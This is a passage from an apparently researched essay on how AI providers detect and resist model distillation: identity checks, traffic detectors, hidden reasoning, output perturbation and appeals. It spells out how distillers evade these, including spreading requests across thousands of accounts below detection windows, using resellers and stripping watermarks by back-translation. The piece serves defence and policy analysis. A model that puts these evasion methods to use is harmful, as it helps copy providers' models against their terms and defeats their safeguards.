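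OpenAI has published good evidence that model controls can prevent part of step 4. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the company tested its models with automated attacks that adapted to the system's replies. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent.

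These figures are averages, and a real distiller can drop the techniques that fail and concentrate on the few that work. One of the companies Anthropic investigated did this after testing more than 12,000 requests. The distiller can still collect every visible answer.

### Cleaning and training

Steps 5 and 6 normally happen on computers that only the distiller controls, so Libon and colleagues treat them as free for the distiller. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that the provider can inspect prompts, change answers and test finished models, but can't control how the distiller processes the answers or trains on them.

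In one experiment, a Qwen teacher with 72 billion parameters answered 1,000 prompts, and 7-billion-parameter students were then trained in several ways. Antidistillation sampling weakened the students trained with QEDKS, a method that expands a few starting questions through templates and follow-up questions. It had little effect on students trained with SeqKD, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers directly, or SODA, in which the student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Trace rewriting weakened students more consistently, but only modestly. A provider has to choose how to alter its answers without knowing which training method the distiller will use.

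Cleaning the training data can also make the student models worse. To remove watermarks, Liu, Zhao and colleagues translated the teacher's answers into French and back before training. This lowered the students' average accuracy from between 56 and 60 per cent to between 49 and 51 per cent. Paraphrasing left accuracy at about 56 per cent but made the students' answers much less like the teacher's. A watermark may therefore hinder a distiller even if they remove it, because the removal spoils part of the training data.

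Further training can make up for much of what a provider withholds. OpenAI trained two versions of a student model on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks, one with the teacher model's exact reasoning and one with the summaries customers see. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After additional training, OKdiario reports, it stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the student trained on summaries did better. OpenAI still thinks hiding the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a student acquires.

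Providers can again see some of the distiller's activity when it sends these jobs back to the teacher. Zhipu had Claude clean its data, and SenseTime used Claude to write and monitor its training software. A distiller that uses the teacher as a grader also has to keep sending it the student's latest attempts. In all these cases the distiller needs working accounts again, so traffic detection and verified access can affect steps they otherwise couldn't.

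Governments have other ways to affect training. IAPS points out that large-scale distillation needs a lot of computing power, so export controls on advanced chips can restrict it. It also suggests using the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The Act requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners identified as having knowingly stolen, or benefited from, important American trade secrets. The government first used the Act in February 2026, but treating a large collection of model outputs as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

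### A campaign of 24,000 accounts

A distiller can choose how much of a campaign each account carries. If a provider investigates only accounts with more than 50,000 unusual requests, Didit explains, a distiller can use 20,000 accounts that make 800 requests each. If the provider lowers the threshold, the distiller adds more accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February had a similar average:

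16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account

The detector built by Liu, Guo and Dong worked best on windows of 1,500 prompts. The average account in the February campaigns sent fewer than half that many, so a provider that applied this window to each account separately would never get a result for most of them. Three linked accounts would together send enough prompts to fill the window.

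A provider could use windows of 100 prompts instead and check each account six times. This would probably work if the account sent only distillation prompts, but resellers mix in other customers' requests. When attack prompts made up a tenth of a 100-prompt window, the detector caught only 4.8 per cent of such windows. If the six results were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be

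1 − (1 − 0.048)⁶ ≈ 26%

Combining three such accounts in one window of 1,500 would raise the chance to about 94 per cent. The provider could notice the campaign without linking all 24,000 accounts, but it would need a reason to group those three.

Combining the wrong accounts makes detection worse. If the provider groups the three accounts with seven honest ones of the same size on the same office network, the share of attack prompts falls from 10 to 3 per cent, and the signal falls to about a tenth of its previous strength. An internet address alone is therefore a poor basis for grouping accounts, even when the provider doesn't intend to ban anyone on that evidence.

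Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million of the exchanges in the February total. It sent them through hundreds of accounts, so the average account sent at least 3,400 and could fill two windows by itself. A provider could have examined these accounts individually, but it would still have had to link them to learn how large the operation was, because Moonshot used different types of account and several access routes.

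Without Moonshot, the average falls to fewer than 575 exchanges per account, since DeepSeek and MiniMax sent about 13.2 million exchanges through the remaining accounts, which numbered at least 23,000. Anthropic has not published how many accounts each company used, so one of them may also have relied on a few busy accounts.

### How the layers depend on one another

Output perturbation depends on query limits, because a distiller can repair much of the damage by asking again. Libon and colleagues note that a distiller's query budget depends on its money, the provider's quotas and monitoring, and how well it can evade those controls. Verified access and traffic detection therefore help determine whether altered answers do lasting harm to a student model.

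In their experiment with 5,231 mathematics problems, doubling the number of queries largely undid the weaker settings of the defence. The limits would have to be strict to prevent this, because at the February average of 667 exchanges per account, a distiller would need 8 accounts to ask each question once and 16 to double the number of queries. Even if a verified identity cost $30, the eight extra accounts would add only $240. Ordinary identity checks would do little to protect the defence on such a small task unless the provider also found the accounts quickly.

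Model controls can make detection easier. A distiller that can see the full reasoning can collect it with ordinary questions. If the provider hides the reasoning, the distiller has to try unusual instructions, such as the repeated one about language in the campaign against Gemini, and a detector can look for these. This advantage disappears if the distiller settles for summaries and visible answers.

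Traffic detection also shows the provider whose identity to check. Didit considers a traffic alert the most valuable reason to repeat an identity check, and advises against rechecking everyone on a fixed schedule. But checks triggered by alerts miss distillers that the detector hasn't noticed.

Verified access helps detection in return by showing which accounts to examine together, but only if the provider has already kept the necessary records. Didit recommends recording network and device details for every paying account from the start, because a provider that notices a campaign months later can't recover logins it didn't record. The argument is sound, although Didit profits from each check. Keeping these records also means holding information about many people who will never come under suspicion.

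### From alert to response

Didit's guide has the provider identify the whole group of accounts, block their identifiers and then confirm that the block works. Adding the human review and appeals that Liu, Guo and Dong recommend gives a fuller sequence:

1. The detector flags an account or a group of accounts.
2. The provider preserves the relevant records before its normal deletion date.
3. Investigators look for other accounts with the same payment details, devices, timing or prompt templates.
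4. A person considers innocent explanations, such as a shared office or a popular coding tool.
5. The provider acts against all the confirmed accounts together and blocks the identifiers they share.
6. Investigators check whether the same prompts return through new accounts, and share useful details with other providers.
7. The provider tells the affected customers and considers their appeals.

Banning the first account immediately can make the third step much harder. The account's operator may change the payment cards, connections and prompts on the remaining accounts before the provider has linked them. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that distillers switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one, so the ban may delay the operator very little.

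In an invented example, an operator runs 30 accounts that each collect 100 exchanges a day. If the provider spends two days finding all 30 and then bans them together, the operator has collected 6,000 exchanges by then. If the provider bans one account immediately, and this warns the operator and delays discovery of the other 29 to the twelfth day, those 29 collect 34,800. The early ban prevents only 200 exchanges over the first two days.

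Waiting is much riskier when a campaign is fast. Alibaba's accounts collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day at their peak, so a two-day investigation could have allowed almost 6 million more. A provider facing that rate should slow or suspend the busiest accounts while it investigates, even though this may alert the operator. A temporary limit on all new accounts would give the operator a less specific warning, but many honest customers would then have to wait.

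Linking accounts before the review also saves staff time. According to OKdiario, OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week over attempts to copy its models. Reviewing 10,000 accounts separately, at ten minutes each, would take about 42 people working a 40-hour week. If the accounts belonged to 100 groups and each group took an hour, three people could review them in the same week. But one mistake about a group would affect every customer in it, so the reviewer should also check whether any member was included on weak evidence.

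Didit recommends that providers observe identity signals for a month before using them to block anyone, to learn how often honest customers share devices or networks. It also suggests exempting trusted customers, such as large engineering teams, from additional identity checks. This would prevent many false alarms, but it would also exempt a thief using a key stolen from one of these customers. The provider should therefore keep monitoring these customers' traffic and apply spending limits.

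Anthropic's new policy, as reported in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude*, allows warnings, limits on speed or volume, suspension and termination. Reviewers can therefore respond to uncertain evidence without closing an account. According to Help Net Security, the American agencies also recommend measures that the customer isn't told about, such as moving a suspected distiller to a weaker model.

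### Whether three layers multiply protection

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the three layers. If each one missed 10 per cent of campaigns and the failures were independent, only one campaign in 1,000 would escape them all:

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

A single reseller can defeat both verified access and traffic detection by supplying accounts that pass identity checks and hiding the distiller's requests among those of other customers, so the two layers' failures are not independent. CNAS also describes how distillers can combine prompts designed to avoid classifiers with purchased credentials and disguised connections. If the 10 per cent of campaigns that get past verified access are the same ones that get past traffic detection, the two layers together miss 10 per cent. Adding model controls with an independent failure rate of 10 per cent would reduce this to 1 per cent, ten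 times the original estimate.

Model controls work better against resellers than the other layers do, because a model that hides its reasoning hides it from every account. But the extra queries that resellers provide make output perturbation less effective. Conversations bought from genuine customers also get past identity checks and most traffic detection.

Experiments by Liu, Zhao and colleagues show that defences can fail together even without a reseller: defences at three different stages all worked against QEDKS but largely failed against SeqKD. Two traffic detectors recognised the generated prompts that QEDKS uses, but could barely distinguish SeqKD's more natural prompts from honest traffic. Antidistillation sampling weakened QEDKS but had little effect on SeqKD. DuFFin, a test that uses diagnostic questions to check whether a finished model is a copy, identified copies made with QEDKS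 but not those made with SeqKD or SODA.

The experiments show that a provider can't calculate its total protection by multiplying results from separate studies, so it has to test all its defences together against the same distiller. They used far fewer prompts than a large campaign, so they can't show how often defences would fail together in practice.

It makes more sense to multiply the defences' effects on the distiller's costs. If hiding the reasoning doubles the number of exchanges a distiller needs, and account checks make each exchange five times as expensive, the total cost rises tenfold. A cheap reseller can remove most of the increase from account checks, but the distiller still needs twice as many exchanges. This assumes that more data can compensate for worse data, which isn't always true. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues increased the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's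 accuracy hardly changed and QEDKS's accuracy fell.

The October fall of 90 to 99 per cent, which Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), is a better measure of a provider's combined defences than the product of three laboratory results. But like any overall result, it doesn't show how much each layer contributed. A provider could find out by switching off one measure at a time for small groups of suspected accounts, though this would let those accounts collect more outputs.

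### Who answers for a wrongful flag

Several companies may contribute to a wrongful ban. For example, an identity supplier might report that two accounts share a device, another AI company might send a warning, and the provider might close both accounts. Didit, an identity supplier, leaves the decision to the provider because it treats a shared device as information rather than proof of abuse.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company's Safeguards team designs the detection systems used to enforce its usage policy. The team also handles appeals against bans. This is efficient because its staff understand the evidence, but a customer may reasonably doubt that the team will recognise a fault in its own detector. A reviewer from outside the team could examine a random sample of rejected appeals.

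Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons between July and December 2025. It received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans, which is about 3 per cent of the appeals and one in 850 of the bans. Between January and June 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million. If customers appealed at the earlier rate, Anthropic would have received about 409,000 appeals.

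The low share of reversals doesn't show that false positives are equally rare. Someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and some honest customers give up or move to a competitor. The figures also combine distillation with all other violations. A separate count of distillation bans, appeals and reversals would show more clearly how often the detectors catch the wrong people.

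Customers can't appeal against a secret downgrade. SecureWorld points out that honest customers with heavy usage may wonder whether they are being downgraded, now that the agencies have publicly recommended the practice. A faulty answer could then cause a dispute even if the provider had changed nothing.

Anthropic had already faced a backlash over secrecy before the agencies published their advice. It then said in June 2026 that it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national-security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). Applying the same rule to suspected distillers would protect honest customers but give up the secrecy that the agencies recommend.

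Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer reaches a model through another company. If Anthropic bans an aggregator's account, the aggregator's honest customers may lose access to Claude because of one distiller. Anthropic's appeal form requires the banned user to log in to claude.ai, so it may not help a customer who has only an account with the aggregator. The aggregator would have to appeal on their behalf, and it may not know which of its customers caused the ban.

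The company that restricts a customer's access should be accountable to that customer, whoever supplied the evidence, because it made the decision and can reverse it. If evidence from an identity supplier or another provider turns out to be wrong, the company should tell them so that they can correct their records. When suspicious requests come through an intermediary's account, the provider should first identify those requests and give the intermediary a chance to remove the customer behind them.
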